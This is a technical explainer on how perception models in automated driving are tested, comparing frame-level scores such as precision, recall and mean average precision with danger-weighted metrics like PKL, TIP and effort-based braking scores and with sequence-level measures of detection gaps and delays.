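# Frame-Level and System-Level Testing of Perception Models in Automated Driving

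## What a frame-level test and a system-level test measure

An automated driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without a human driver, using cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Its perception model is the learned component that turns the sensor data into a description of the surroundings, usually a list of nearby road users with their positions, sizes and speeds. Engineers mostly test this component separately, by running it on recorded data and comparing its output with human-made labels one frame at a time. A frame is a single sensor snapshot and the perception output for it. Regulators and the public, however, want to know how often the vehicle will hurt someone. A good score on recorded frames is some evidence about that, but it is hard to say how much.

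### From sensor to brake

*Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (Mori, 2024) distinguishes end-to-end systems, which map sensor input directly to a driving path, from modular systems, which have separate parts for sensing, planning and acting. In a modular system, the sensing part usually passes a list of objects to the planning part. Perception can be tested separately only if the system is modular or at least produces some readable intermediate output.

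Suppose a modular car is travelling at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The sensors deliver ten frames a second. On each frame the detector, the part of the perception model that finds objects, outputs a box around the pedestrian, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The tracker links these boxes across frames. It needs several of them to estimate the pedestrian's speed and direction, and it can keep the pedestrian on its list of tracked objects for a short while if the detector misses them in a frame. The planner calculates from this list that the paths of the car and the pedestrian will cross, and issues a braking command. The controller converts that command into brake pressure.

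At a firm deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop. That leaves 24 metres, or about 17 frames, for everything that has to happen before the brakes take effect. Missing one frame hardly matters here, but missing fifteen in a row would probably lead to a collision.

### How a frame-level test produces a score

The tester must first match predicted boxes to real objects. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the overlap is 0.6. This counts as a true detection if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7 the prediction becomes a false detection, or "false positive" (a detection with no matching real object), and the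 pedestrian becomes a missed detection, or "false negative".

Two ratios follow from the counts. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Both depend on how confident a detection must be before the tester counts it, so benchmarks sweep through the confidence scores. Here is a made-up test set with five labelled pedestrians and six detections, in order of confidence:

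| Confidence | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | true | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | true | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.80 | false | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | true | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.50 | false | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| 0.40 | true | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/5 = 0.80 |

If the tester keeps all six detections, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.80 and one pedestrian goes undetected. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) defines average precision as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each true detection adds a strip 0.2 wide, so the area is 0.2 × (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67), or about 0.68. Mean average precision averages this figure over the object classes. If the same detector scores 0.88 on cars, its mean average precision over the two classes is 0.78.

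*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that average precision and average recall serve to compare algorithms and give fairly little information about the absolute performance of any one of them. A developer can use these scores to tell whether this month's detector beats last month's, but there is no value of mean average precision at which a detector becomes good enough for driving.

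### The matching rule can change the counts

Even the counts of true, false and missed detections depend on choices that testers often make without writing them down. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) goes through these choices. A tester has to decide whether a cyclist hidden behind a truck counts as missed, and whether a pedestrian far from the road counts at all. If the detector finds a pedestrian but labels the person a cyclist, the tester could count one true detection with the wrong class, or a missed pedestrian plus a false cyclist.

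In one of his examples, the detector finds only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 12 metres long and the predicted box covers the last 4, the overlap is one third, below the common threshold of 0.5. The centres of the two boxes are 4 metres apart, so the pair also fails the other common rule, which allows 2 metres. The tester therefore records one false detection and one missed detection, although the detector correctly located the part of the truck that a following car could hit.

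*Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) scored the output of one tracker on nuScenes, a public dataset of real urban drives, and changed only the matching rule. For cars, requiring an overlap of at least 0.5 gave 26,214 true, 2,499 false and 32,103 missed detections. Requiring a centre distance of at most 2 metres gave 27,534 true, 1,179 false and 30,783 missed. The looser distance rule more than halved the false detections, although the perception output was the same. It also accepts a predicted car that faces 90 degrees the wrong way, as long as its centre is in the right place.

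Test results also depend on timing rules. Hoss applied the checklist to the nuScenes tracking benchmark and found that it scores only two frames a second, so a car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres between scored frames. The benchmark also excludes objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on class. It does not account for computing time when matching objects, so a detector that took a full second to produce its boxes would get the same counts as an instant one. Hoss also applied the checklist to an earlier test of his own and marked several of its details as "not published".

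### Frames, sequences and whole vehicles

Frame-level tests cover the smallest part of the chain from sensor to brake, and other tests cover progressively more of it.

| Test | Input | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-level | separate snapshots | the object list on each frame, then an average |
| Sequence-level | consecutive frames | the object list over time, including how long an object goes missing |
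| System-level | a scenario in simulation, on a track or on the road | what the vehicle does |

A scenario is a description of a stretch of driving, including the road, actors, movements and conditions, that testers can run as a test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets out simple scenarios for automated valet parking. Testers place the smallest road user that the system can detect and react to in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The car must stop, then drive on once the path is clear. The result does not include the number of frames in which the detector missed the road user as the car approached.

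Tests can also be classified as open-loop or closed-loop, independently of this scale. In an open-loop test, the inputs are fixed and the system's output cannot change them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes perception in such a test as a passive observer of the scenario. This has a large practical advantage, because engineers can run any number of perception models on the same real recording and compare them fairly. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle and so changes what the sensors pick up next.

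Frame-level and sequence-level tests of perception are normally open loop, and system-level tests are normally closed loop, but a system-level test can also be open loop. Mori describes "silent testing", in which a complete driving function runs in a car that a human is driving, and engineers compare its output with the driver's actions. The loop is open because the function does not control the car, so the test cannot show how other road users would have responded to it.

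### What a safety claim states

A safety claim puts a limit on harm per hour or kilometre within an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to drive. For example, a claim might be that the vehicle causes fewer than one injury per million hours on city streets at up to 50 km/h, in daylight and without snow.

The law requires claims of roughly this kind. The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published in the EUR-Lex legal database, require the vehicle to be free of unreasonable safety risks. Manufacturers must define acceptance criteria for the risk that remains in the operational design domain, taking account of any available accident data. On 24 June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, which also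 requires proof that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Recall is a ratio of two counts, so it does not measure failures per hour or per kilometre. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.99, the car always has one pedestrian in view, and the sensors deliver ten frames a second. The detector would then miss the pedestrian in 360 of the 36,000 frames it processes each hour. Hoss and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua that safety-critical failures should occur about once in a billion hours. To meet that target, no more than about one in 360 billion of this detector's misses could lead to a safety-critical failure. This may be true, since nearly all misses are harmless, but recall alone cannot establish it. The failure rate also depends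 on exposure, meaning how often the vehicle meets a situation in which a miss would be dangerous, and on how the rest of the system responds to the miss.

For the same reason, Hoss and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole vehicle and write that perception "can at best be reliable". Mori likewise points out that limits on accident rates do not apply directly to a component that does not control the brakes.

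### What an average over frames leaves out

Frame-level recall does not measure how long an error lasts. The 360 misses in an hour could be 360 isolated frames, each of which a tracker would bridge, or 12 runs of three seconds, each long enough for the car in the example above to reach the pedestrian without braking. Recall is 0.99 in both cases. Hoss allows that a tester might reasonably ignore a single missed frame if someone can show that it is irrelevant to the driving task.

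The average also does not depend on which object the error concerns. *EPSM* (2025) contains a constructed example in which a car approaches an intersection and the detector misses only the vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 during the approach because the detector handles everything else well. The paper's own safety score for the missed vehicle falls from 0.74 in the first frame to 0.04 in the 28th.

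The effect of a perception error also depends on what later components do with the output. Hoss notes that a true detection can be dangerous if the estimated speed is wrong. Missing an object can be harmless if it is far enough away. Hoss and colleagues discuss a pedestrian whom the perception model classifies as a cyclist. The effect of this error depends on whether the planner gives cyclists less room than pedestrians. The same perception error can therefore be serious with one planner and trivial with another, and a software update to the planner can change which errors matter.

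Finally, a frame-level test omits the vehicle's response to the perception model's output. In a recording, the next frame is the same whatever the model outputs. A person was usually driving the recorded car and slowed down on seeing a pedestrian ahead, so the test frames show a careful approach that the system under test might not have produced. A system that detects the pedestrian late would be closer to the pedestrian and moving faster at the next frame than the recorded car was. A system that brakes for a nonexistent object would create a situation that the recording does not contain, such as braking with a truck close behind.

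Researchers and engineers have taken four broad positions on how to deal with these omissions:

- Keep the frame-level test but weight each error by its danger, for example by the braking that it would call for, as in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026).
- Score perception over consecutive frames, so that a long detection gap (an unbroken run of frames in which the same object is missing) counts for more than scattered misses.
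- Test the whole vehicle in scenarios and judge it by what it does.
- Keep the frame error rates and connect them to crash rates by an explicit argument, as part of a safety case, which is a structured and evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

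## The case for frame-level testing with errors weighted by danger

Supporters of frame-level testing would keep the test for its practical advantages and change only how it counts errors. The test uses real sensor data, including glare, rain and half-hidden pedestrians that a simulator would have to imitate. Because every model runs on the same recording, a change in the score after retraining must come from the new model, and a rerun takes only computing time. The test also isolates one component. If a box is missing from a recorded frame, the cause is the detector or, occasionally, a bad label, whereas late braking in a whole-vehicle test could come from the detector, the tracker, the planner or the brakes.

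Road tests and simulated drives both have drawbacks. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, point out that failures come mostly from rare situations, so testing a fairly good system on the road takes a very large number of miles, and no two drives are alike. Simulated drives are repeatable, but Philion and colleagues thought the simulators of 2020 gave biased estimates of real performance. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, describe road tests as extremely costly but often the only way to find out whether a new perception model improves the driving.

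On this view, because ordinary frame scores give every error the same weight, testers should weight errors by their danger rather than give up frame-level testing.

### Two detectors with equal recall

Suppose a test set has two frames with five labelled cars in each, and the test car is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) in both. In the first frame, a stationary car is 25 metres ahead in the same lane. In the second, a car 25 metres ahead is moving at 12 m/s. Detector A misses only the stationary car and detector B misses only the moving one. Each finds nine cars out of ten, so both have a recall of 0.9.

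Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed. It is 25/14, or 1.8 seconds, for the car that A misses, and 25/2, or 12.5 seconds, for the car that B misses. The braking needed to avoid a collision is

required braking = (closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time)).

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, this comes to 4.7 m/s² for A's miss and 0.08 m/s² for B's. If both cars hold their speed and the misses continue, the difference grows:

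| Time since the first missed frame | Braking needed, detector A | Braking needed, detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.7 m/s² | 0.08 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 7.1 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² |
| 1.0 s | 14.4 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² |

Emergency braking on a good road reaches about 10 m/s², so one second into A's miss, braking can no longer prevent the collision. Weighting errors by distance alone would not distinguish the two detectors, because each missed car was 25 metres away when the miss began.

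### Relevance rules based on distance and time

The simplest fix is a rule that specifies which objects a detector must not miss. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues based theirs on distance in *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021). They ran a neural network on 486 simulated images containing 1,196 pedestrians and found that the overlap between predicted and true pedestrian pixels fell roughly linearly with distance. They could also choose a detection threshold at which the network found every pedestrian within a given range. This suggests a checkable requirement that allows no misses nearby and some further away.

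Other rules take speed into account. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) uses the safety distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. If an undetected object comes within its safety distance during the predicted braking time, the score falls according to the likely injury. In one recorded scene, with speeds raised to create a hypothetical collision, the detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones, giving 100% precision and 56% recall. The safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the collision would probably have killed.

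These rules can classify the same object differently. One braking-distance rule treats an object as relevant within 1.1 × (v × t + v²/2a), where v is the car's speed, t the system delay and a the maximum braking. At 14 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², this distance is 22.6 metres. Under this rule, the stationary car that detector A missed would be irrelevant at 25 metres and relevant a fifth of a second later. A time-to-collision rule would treat it as relevant at 25 metres with a threshold of 2 seconds, but not 1 second.

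In *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) compared such rules on 159 crashes (4,995 frames) from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset. They applied each rule to the true positions and speeds and recorded whether the rule marked the other vehicle in the crash as critical.

| Rule | Crashes with at least one frame marked | Share of frames marked | Mean time from first mark to crash |
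|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision under 1 s | 97.7% | 17.1% | 1.1 s |
| Time to collision under 4 s | 97.7% | 34.6% | 2.6 s |
| RSS distances, 1 m lateral margin | 89.5% | 18.8% | 1.7 s |
| Braking distance | 95.3% | 58.3% | 4.0 s |
| SACRED, a set of motorway rules | 100% | 97.9% | 5.7 s |
| Time to accident under 1.5 s | 100% | 97.6% | 5.7 s |

Combining rules raised the figures further. Applying a rule in both directions, from the test car to the other vehicle and back, also raised them, and it doubled the share of frames that the RSS distances marked.

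However, the comparison has a serious gap. Gamerdinger and colleagues counted only whether a rule marked the vehicle that later crashed, not how many harmless vehicles it also marked, so a rule that marked every object in every frame would get a perfect result. The formula they print for time to accident contains the test car's speed and a mean speed but no distance, so its result is the same whether a car is 5 metres or 500 metres away. Marking a vehicle in only a small share of frames is not always a fault, since the vehicle may not yet pose a danger five seconds before a crash. The results show that the RSS distances and short time-to-collision thresholds leave the other vehicle unmarked for most of the approach, but not which rule best separates dangerous misses from harmless ones.

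### A combined score for objects and lanes

The same research group built on this comparison in *EPSM* (December 2025). It gives each object a criticality between 0 and 1, using the highest of three values: one from time to collision, one from the closest predicted approach, and one for vehicles coming from behind. It multiplies this by the likely severity of a collision, estimated from statistical models of real accidents. The worst case counts 16 times and the second worst four times, which keeps a large number of harmless, correctly detected cars from hiding one dangerous miss.

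A second score measures how well the system has found its lane. The combined score is closer to the lower of the two. With an object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3, it is about 0.39, while a plain average would be 0.6. A final step adjusts for how the two errors interact. Missing a car in the next lane matters less if the system has located its own lane correctly, and more if it has mistaken the next lane for its own.

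On the 159 DeepAccident crashes, the mean F1 score for objects was 0.97, but the mean combined safety score was 0.55 and the lowest was 0.01. The detections came from statistical sensor models with adjustable errors, so the experiment shows how the score behaves but does not rank any real detector. Some of the score's constants are also debatable. For example, a pedestrian gets full criticality within a circle of about 5 to 6 metres. This radius depends on walking speed and not on the car's speed, and a car at 50 km/h covers it in less than half a second.

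### Comparing the plans

Philion and colleagues instead measured how much a perception error would change the car's plan. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes to predict where a driver would go next. The network takes a map and the boxes around other road users during the past two seconds. For each quarter-second step up to four seconds ahead, it outputs the probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre square of a grid.

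The tester runs this planner twice for the same moment, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output. The score is the planning KL divergence, or PKL:

PKL = sum over future time steps of D(P_true ‖ P_detected)

P_true is the set of probabilities that the planner produces from the labelled objects, and P_detected is the set it produces from the detected ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. To calculate it, the tester multiplies each cell's P_true by the logarithm of P_true/P_detected and adds up the results. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse. The tester repeats this across the dataset and takes the mean and median, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes.

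Consider a simplified case with one time step and two cells. Suppose that when the detector reports a pedestrian, the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to stopping and 0.1 to driving on. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind, the probabilities might move only to 0.88 and 0.12, for a divergence of 0.002. The planner learned from human driving that cars behind matter less, so nobody had to write a rule for it.

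In tests on nuScenes, PKL got worse when Philion and colleagues removed nearer or faster vehicles from the detections. The nuScenes detection score, which combines mean average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed, hardly changed. They then chose 75 scenes in which the two scores ranked two sets of errors differently, and asked online workers which set was more dangerous. Of 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. However, the errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that workers had not understood what a missed or false detection was.

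### Comparing the costs of plans

Li and Yang object that a change of plan is a poor measure of harm. A false traffic cone might send the car on a long but safe detour, while a small error in a real cone's position might shift the path only slightly but make the car hit the cone. PKL could rate the detour as worse. Li and Yang therefore measure how the error changes the values the planner assigns to its options.

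Their method, called TIP after the paper's title, applies to planners that give each possible path a utility, a number that rises with safety, comfort and progress. Let the best path be the one with the highest expected utility given the true objects. For every other path the tester calculates

change = [U_detected(best) − U_detected(other)] − [U_true(best) − U_true(other)].

The score is the lowest value over all the paths. It is 0 if the error does not weaken the case for the best path, and it becomes more negative the more the error weakens that case.

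In one of their examples, a car 2 metres wide is on a road 6 metres wide, with a cone near the edge. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car would hit the cone and 0 otherwise, while hard braking always has a utility of −5. The cone is actually well clear of the car's path, so driving on is better than braking by 5. The perception model wrongly places the cone in the car's path, which makes driving on look worse than braking by 5, a change of −10 in the difference between the two utilities.

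A false object can also disturb the planner without changing the path much. An appendix to *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* describes a case where false objects appeared close to the car. The planned path stayed nearly the same, with a PKL of −0.25 (the paper reverses the sign), while TIP was −61.7. The two scales are not comparable, but PKL was near its best value and TIP was far from its best value.

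Li and Yang also removed a stationary vehicle from the detections at different distances ahead of a car moving at 14 m/s. The PKL score was worst when the missed vehicle was nearest. The TIP score was worst when the vehicle was 30 metres away, which was about the car's stopping distance, because detecting it there would just have prevented the collision. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit it anyway. This distinction is useful, but the nearer misses still matter. Under the example's braking limit of 4 m/s², detecting the vehicle at 20 metres would have cut the impact speed from 14 to roughly 9 m/s. Whether TIP reflects this reduction depends on how the utility function treats slower collisions.

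The choice of score can affect development decisions. Li and Yang tested one detector on the same 1,000 recorded scenarios over 15 rounds of training. The nuScenes detection score tended to rise throughout, while neither PKL nor TIP improved much after the seventh round. Li and Yang also asked 10 drivers to compare 258 pairs of scenarios with real perception errors. The drivers' judgments matched TIP in 82% of the cases where it differed from the nuScenes score, and in 61% of the cases where it differed from PKL.

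Agreement with human judgement is weaker evidence than agreement with how the car then drives. For networks that steer the car directly, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* found that two models with identical offline error could drive very differently.

### Measuring the effort to avoid a collision

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, from March 2026, proposes metrics that don't require a planner. They express each error as an amount of braking or steering, which is easier to interpret than a divergence or a utility. A count of dangerous misses is also a natural input for a failure-rate model such as the one by Oboril and colleagues.

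The calculation begins by matching predicted objects to labelled ones, with a limit of 2 metres between centres. For each unmatched object, a filter then checks whether a collision is physically possible in the next five seconds. It surrounds the test car and the other object with ellipses that grow over time to cover a range of moderate acceleration, braking and swerving. If the ellipses never overlap, the error gets no weight. Otherwise, it gets one or more of three scores:

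- **Maximum Deceleration Rate** applies to a missed object. It is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment of the miss, up to a cap of 10 m/s². For objects at constant speed it follows the braking formula in the example above, and the full version also allows for the object's own acceleration.
- **False Speed Reduction** applies to a false object. It is the average braking that the object would call for, multiplied by the number of seconds it persists.
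- **Lateral Evasion Acceleration** applies to both. It is the smallest sideways acceleration that would steer the car clear, or 2 × (sideways distance needed)/(time available)².

The second score, False Speed Reduction, depends heavily on how long an error lasts. In one nuScenes scene, a false object that required braking of 1.46 m/s² lasted 24 frames, or 12 seconds at two frames a second, and scored 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only three frames, and scored about 9.5 m/s.

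The experiments covered cars and trucks in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, with three combinations of detector and tracker. Errors belonging to the same object count as one track. A missed track is critical if it calls for braking of at least 4 m/s², and a false track if its False Speed Reduction is at least 2.5 m/s. The results for cars were:

| Dataset | System | Recall | Missed tracks (critical) | False tracks (critical) |
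|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | AB3DMOT | 0.70 | 3,252 (696) | 36,239 (4,816) |
| nuScenes | CenterPoint | 0.67 | 3,554 (764) | 40,172 (3,468) |
| nuScenes | BEVFusion | 0.60 | 3,865 (919) | 3,440 (454) |
| Argoverse 2 | AB3DMOT | 0.54 | 9,074 (2,024) | 56,614 (312) |
| Argoverse 2 | CenterPoint | 0.60 | 8,162 (1,560) | 108,054 (372) |
| Argoverse 2 | BEVFusion | 0.56 | 8,617 (1,827) | 7,490 (100) |

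Across the experiments, 65 to 93% of errors fell below the chosen criticality thresholds, which supports the claim that a plain error count overstates the danger. The weighting also reversed one comparison. On nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer false cars than CenterPoint but more critical ones, because its false objects lasted longer. The weighting did not change the ranking for missed cars. On both datasets, the system with the highest recall also had the fewest critical misses, and the one with the lowest recall had the most.

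The percentages depend heavily on the collision filter, which doesn't account for lanes or road boundaries. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the test car's path, at a median sideways distance of more than 20 metres, so many probably could not have caused a crash. The paper also reports results for a stricter filter that moves each vehicle along a single predicted path. With this filter, the number of critical missed tracks on nuScenes, over all three systems and both vehicle classes, fell from 2,946 to 47, which is less than half a percent of all missed tracks. But the stricter filter can miss collisions caused by a later turn or swerve. The experiment is therefore good evidence that most errors are harmless, but it is a poor guide to how many are dangerous. The paper recommends using the scores to find cases to examine, not to certify safety.

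### Disagreement between the metrics

Safety metrics can disagree about which errors are dangerous. If the metrics are well designed, this suggests that danger is not a fixed property of each error. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model, which weights objects by distance, time to collision and whether their path crosses the car's. They ran one detector on 894 nuScenes samples and found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between the two scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they deliberately removed detections near the car and kept only scenes with at most four cars.

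In one scene, as the test car turned right at an intersection, the two metrics ranked two detectors in opposite order. Rønnestad and colleagues then deleted the nearest car from one detector's output, and that detector's PKL improved slightly, from 3.67 to 3.31. It is hard to see how missing the nearest car could make the detector safer. A likely explanation is that the deletion happened to offset another error, bringing the planned path closer to the original.

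The effort-based scores also disagree with time to collision. Of 3,237 missed tracks that required braking above 3 m/s², 42% never had a time to collision below 2 seconds. Braking and steering effort can disagree with each other too. The detector missed one car directly ahead for 38 frames. Avoiding that car required either the maximum braking of 10 m/s² or a sideways acceleration of only about 0.5 m/s², a gentle lane change that is safe only if the next lane is free.

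Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using PKL and the Object Criticality Model together, since PKL is more sensitive to false objects and the Object Criticality Model to missed ones. This is sensible for finding faults, but it does not help much when the two results conflict and a developer has to decide whether a detector is good enough.

### The planner inside the score

A planner-based score also depends on the planner's weaknesses. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) calculated PKL for all entries in the nuScenes detection challenge. The PKL ranking closely followed mean average precision across all entries, with a correlation of 0.93. But among the stronger detectors, where a developer most needs to know which ranking to trust, the correlation dropped to 0.47.

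PKL sometimes improved when detection got worse. At night, one lidar detector's mean average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.37, yet its median PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier roads made planning easier. They also placed a ring of false cars 3 metres from the test car, and PKL improved from 217 with 10 false cars to 179 with 30. The planner may have searched for a path through the smaller ring but kept the car still in the larger one. It also had no destination, so at an intersection it might have no way to determine which way the car was meant to turn.

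Li and Yang accept that scores from different planners are not comparable and that testers should validate a planner before using it this way. Lyssenko and colleagues go further and argue that PKL evaluates an entire driving system instead of a single component, which would remove one of the main advantages of frame tests. That goes too far, because a tester can hold the planner fixed while changing the detector. The choice of planner still involves a trade-off. A fixed public planner keeps results comparable over the years, but it will not drive the car. The car's own planner is more relevant, but each update to it can change the scores of an unchanged detector.

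### Moments and tracks

Weighting corrects for the importance of an error, but does not by itself take account of how long the error lasts. The metrics differ in this respect:

| Metric | Treatment of time |
|---|---|
| Distance, braking-distance and time-to-collision rules | each frame separately |
| Object Criticality Model | each frame separately |
| *EPSM* | one score per frame; no tracking term |
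| PKL | one score per moment, from two seconds of detections |
| TIP | one score per moment, from a short perception sequence |
| Volk and colleagues' safety score | one score per scenario, including detection delay and tracking quality |
| False Speed Reduction | adds up braking over the life of a false track |
| Maximum Deceleration Rate | highest value over a missed track |
| Lateral Evasion Acceleration | highest value over a missed or false track |

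The three effort-based scores work on whole tracks, and Volk and colleagues' score covers a whole scenario. Among the effort-based scores, only False Speed Reduction rises directly with the length of the error. Maximum Deceleration Rate measures only the worst moment. If a detector misses a car for a single frame when the required braking is 5 m/s², the score is 5, the same as if it misses the car for three seconds and the required braking peaks at 5 m/s². Yet a tracker would probably bridge the first gap and lose the car during the second.

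## The case for testing sequences of frames

Trackers differ in how long a gap in detections they can bridge. Pham, Costa and colleagues report in *ADPerf* (2025) that the tracker in Autoware, an open-source driving system, drops an object that has gone undetected for more than a second. At ten frames a second, a dozen misses in a row can therefore make it drop a pedestrian. If the object is detected again later, it counts as new, and the system has no past positions from which to predict its path.

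Engineers who favour sequence-level tests conclude that a test must follow at least one object through time to provide useful evidence. One frame shows whether the detector found the object at that instant, but not whether the detector had already been missing it for a second. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) likewise consider frame-by-frame scores inadequate for judging a perception model that has to work inside a vehicle.

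### Two detectors with different gaps

Suppose two detectors run at 10 frames a second with one pedestrian always in view, and each misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames. Both have a recall of 0.9. A two-state Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one, can describe how seen and missed frames follow each other. It needs two numbers: *a*, the chance that a miss follows a seen frame, and *b*, the chance that a detection follows a missed frame. In the long run,

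share of frames missed = a / (a + b)

mean gap = 1 / b frames

share of gaps that reach n frames = (1 − b)^(n − 1)

The last formula holds because a gap of n frames needs n − 1 further misses after the first.

The first detector's misses are independent, so the chance of a miss is 0.1 regardless of the previous frame, which gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The second detector's gaps average 10 frames, so b = 0.1, and solving a / (a + 0.1) = 0.1 gives a = 1/90, or about 0.011. Each detector misses 3,600 of the 36,000 frames in an hour.

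| | Independent misses | Gaps averaging 10 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Gaps per hour | 3,600 / 1.11 = 3,240 | 3,600 / 10 = 360 |
| Share of gaps reaching 14 frames | 0.1^13 | 0.9^13 = 0.254 |
| Such gaps per hour | 0.0000000003 | 91 |

A gap of 14 frames lasts 1.4 seconds, which in some situations is as long as a car can wait before braking. The second detector has such a gap about every 40 seconds, while the first would have one about every three billion hours.

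Dependence between frames also makes a test set less informative. In this model the correlation between neighbouring frames is 1 − a − b, or 0.89 for the second detector. This multiplies the variance of the measured miss rate by (1 + 0.89)/(1 − 0.89), or about 17. An hour of its frames is therefore only as informative about the miss rate as roughly 2,100 independent frames, and a tester who treats all 36,000 as independent will be far too confident in the measured rate.

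Real detectors miss some objects for much longer than they would if their errors were independent from frame to frame. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) ran three detectors on 120 video clips containing 666 objects, including animals and vehicles. They counted the frames between each object's appearance and its first detection. If the chance of detection were the same and independent in every frame, the mean delay would determine how many objects stay undetected for more than 100 frames.

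| Detector | Expected share over 100 frames | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| R-FCN | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| R-FCN with deep feature flow | 10.2% | 14.3% |

In the examples of very late detection that Mao and colleagues show, the objects are tiny, blurred or partly hidden. Some objects are apparently hard to detect in frame after frame, which affects the planner in the same way as a detector's occasional bad spells, though the cause is different. Based on these data, the two-state chain may be too optimistic, because it allows for bad spells but not for some objects being harder to detect than others. However, these are delays in first detection, and gaps in the middle of a track might follow another pattern.

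### Longest gap and delay to first detection

The most direct sequence-level measure is the longest gap, meaning the largest number of consecutive frames in which the detector missed the same object. It is easy to understand but tends to grow with the amount of data. The second detector's longest gap would typically be about 60 frames in one hour of driving and about 80 in ten hours. The number of gaps per hour that exceed a fixed limit does not have this problem, and engineers can choose the limit to suit the tracker and the time available for braking. Both measures need frequent labels. The nuScenes tracking benchmark scores two frames a second, so it would capture only two or three frames of a 1.4-second gap.

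Delay to first detection measures the gap at the start of a track. *CaTDet* (2018) proposed measuring the mean delay at a fixed precision, because the first detection determines how early the system can respond. Some limit on false detections is needed, since a detector could otherwise achieve zero delay by reporting objects everywhere. Mao and colleagues found a flaw in using precision as that limit. In their example, a higher confidence score on the fourth frame raises precision, which lets the tester lower the confidence threshold until a weak detection on the first frame counts. The delay falls from two frames to zero although nothing changed in the early frames.

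Their own measure, average delay, limits the number of false detections per real object. The tester repeats the calculation at six limits, from 0.1 to 3.2 false detections per real object:

1. Count the frames from each object's appearance to its first detection, entering any delay above 30 frames as 30.
2. Take the mean delay D and convert it to a detection probability, p = 1/(D + 1).
3. Average p over the six limits and convert the result back: average delay = 1/p − 1.

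With two limits and mean delays of 4 and 19 frames, the probabilities would be 0.20 and 0.05. Their mean would be 0.125, which gives an average delay of 7 frames, whereas a plain mean of the delays would be 11.5. Mao and colleagues wanted small delays to count for more because they consider the step from 0 to 1 frame more important than the step from 14 to 15. This is debatable for a car, which at 14 m/s and ten frames a second travels the same 1.4 metres during each frame of delay.

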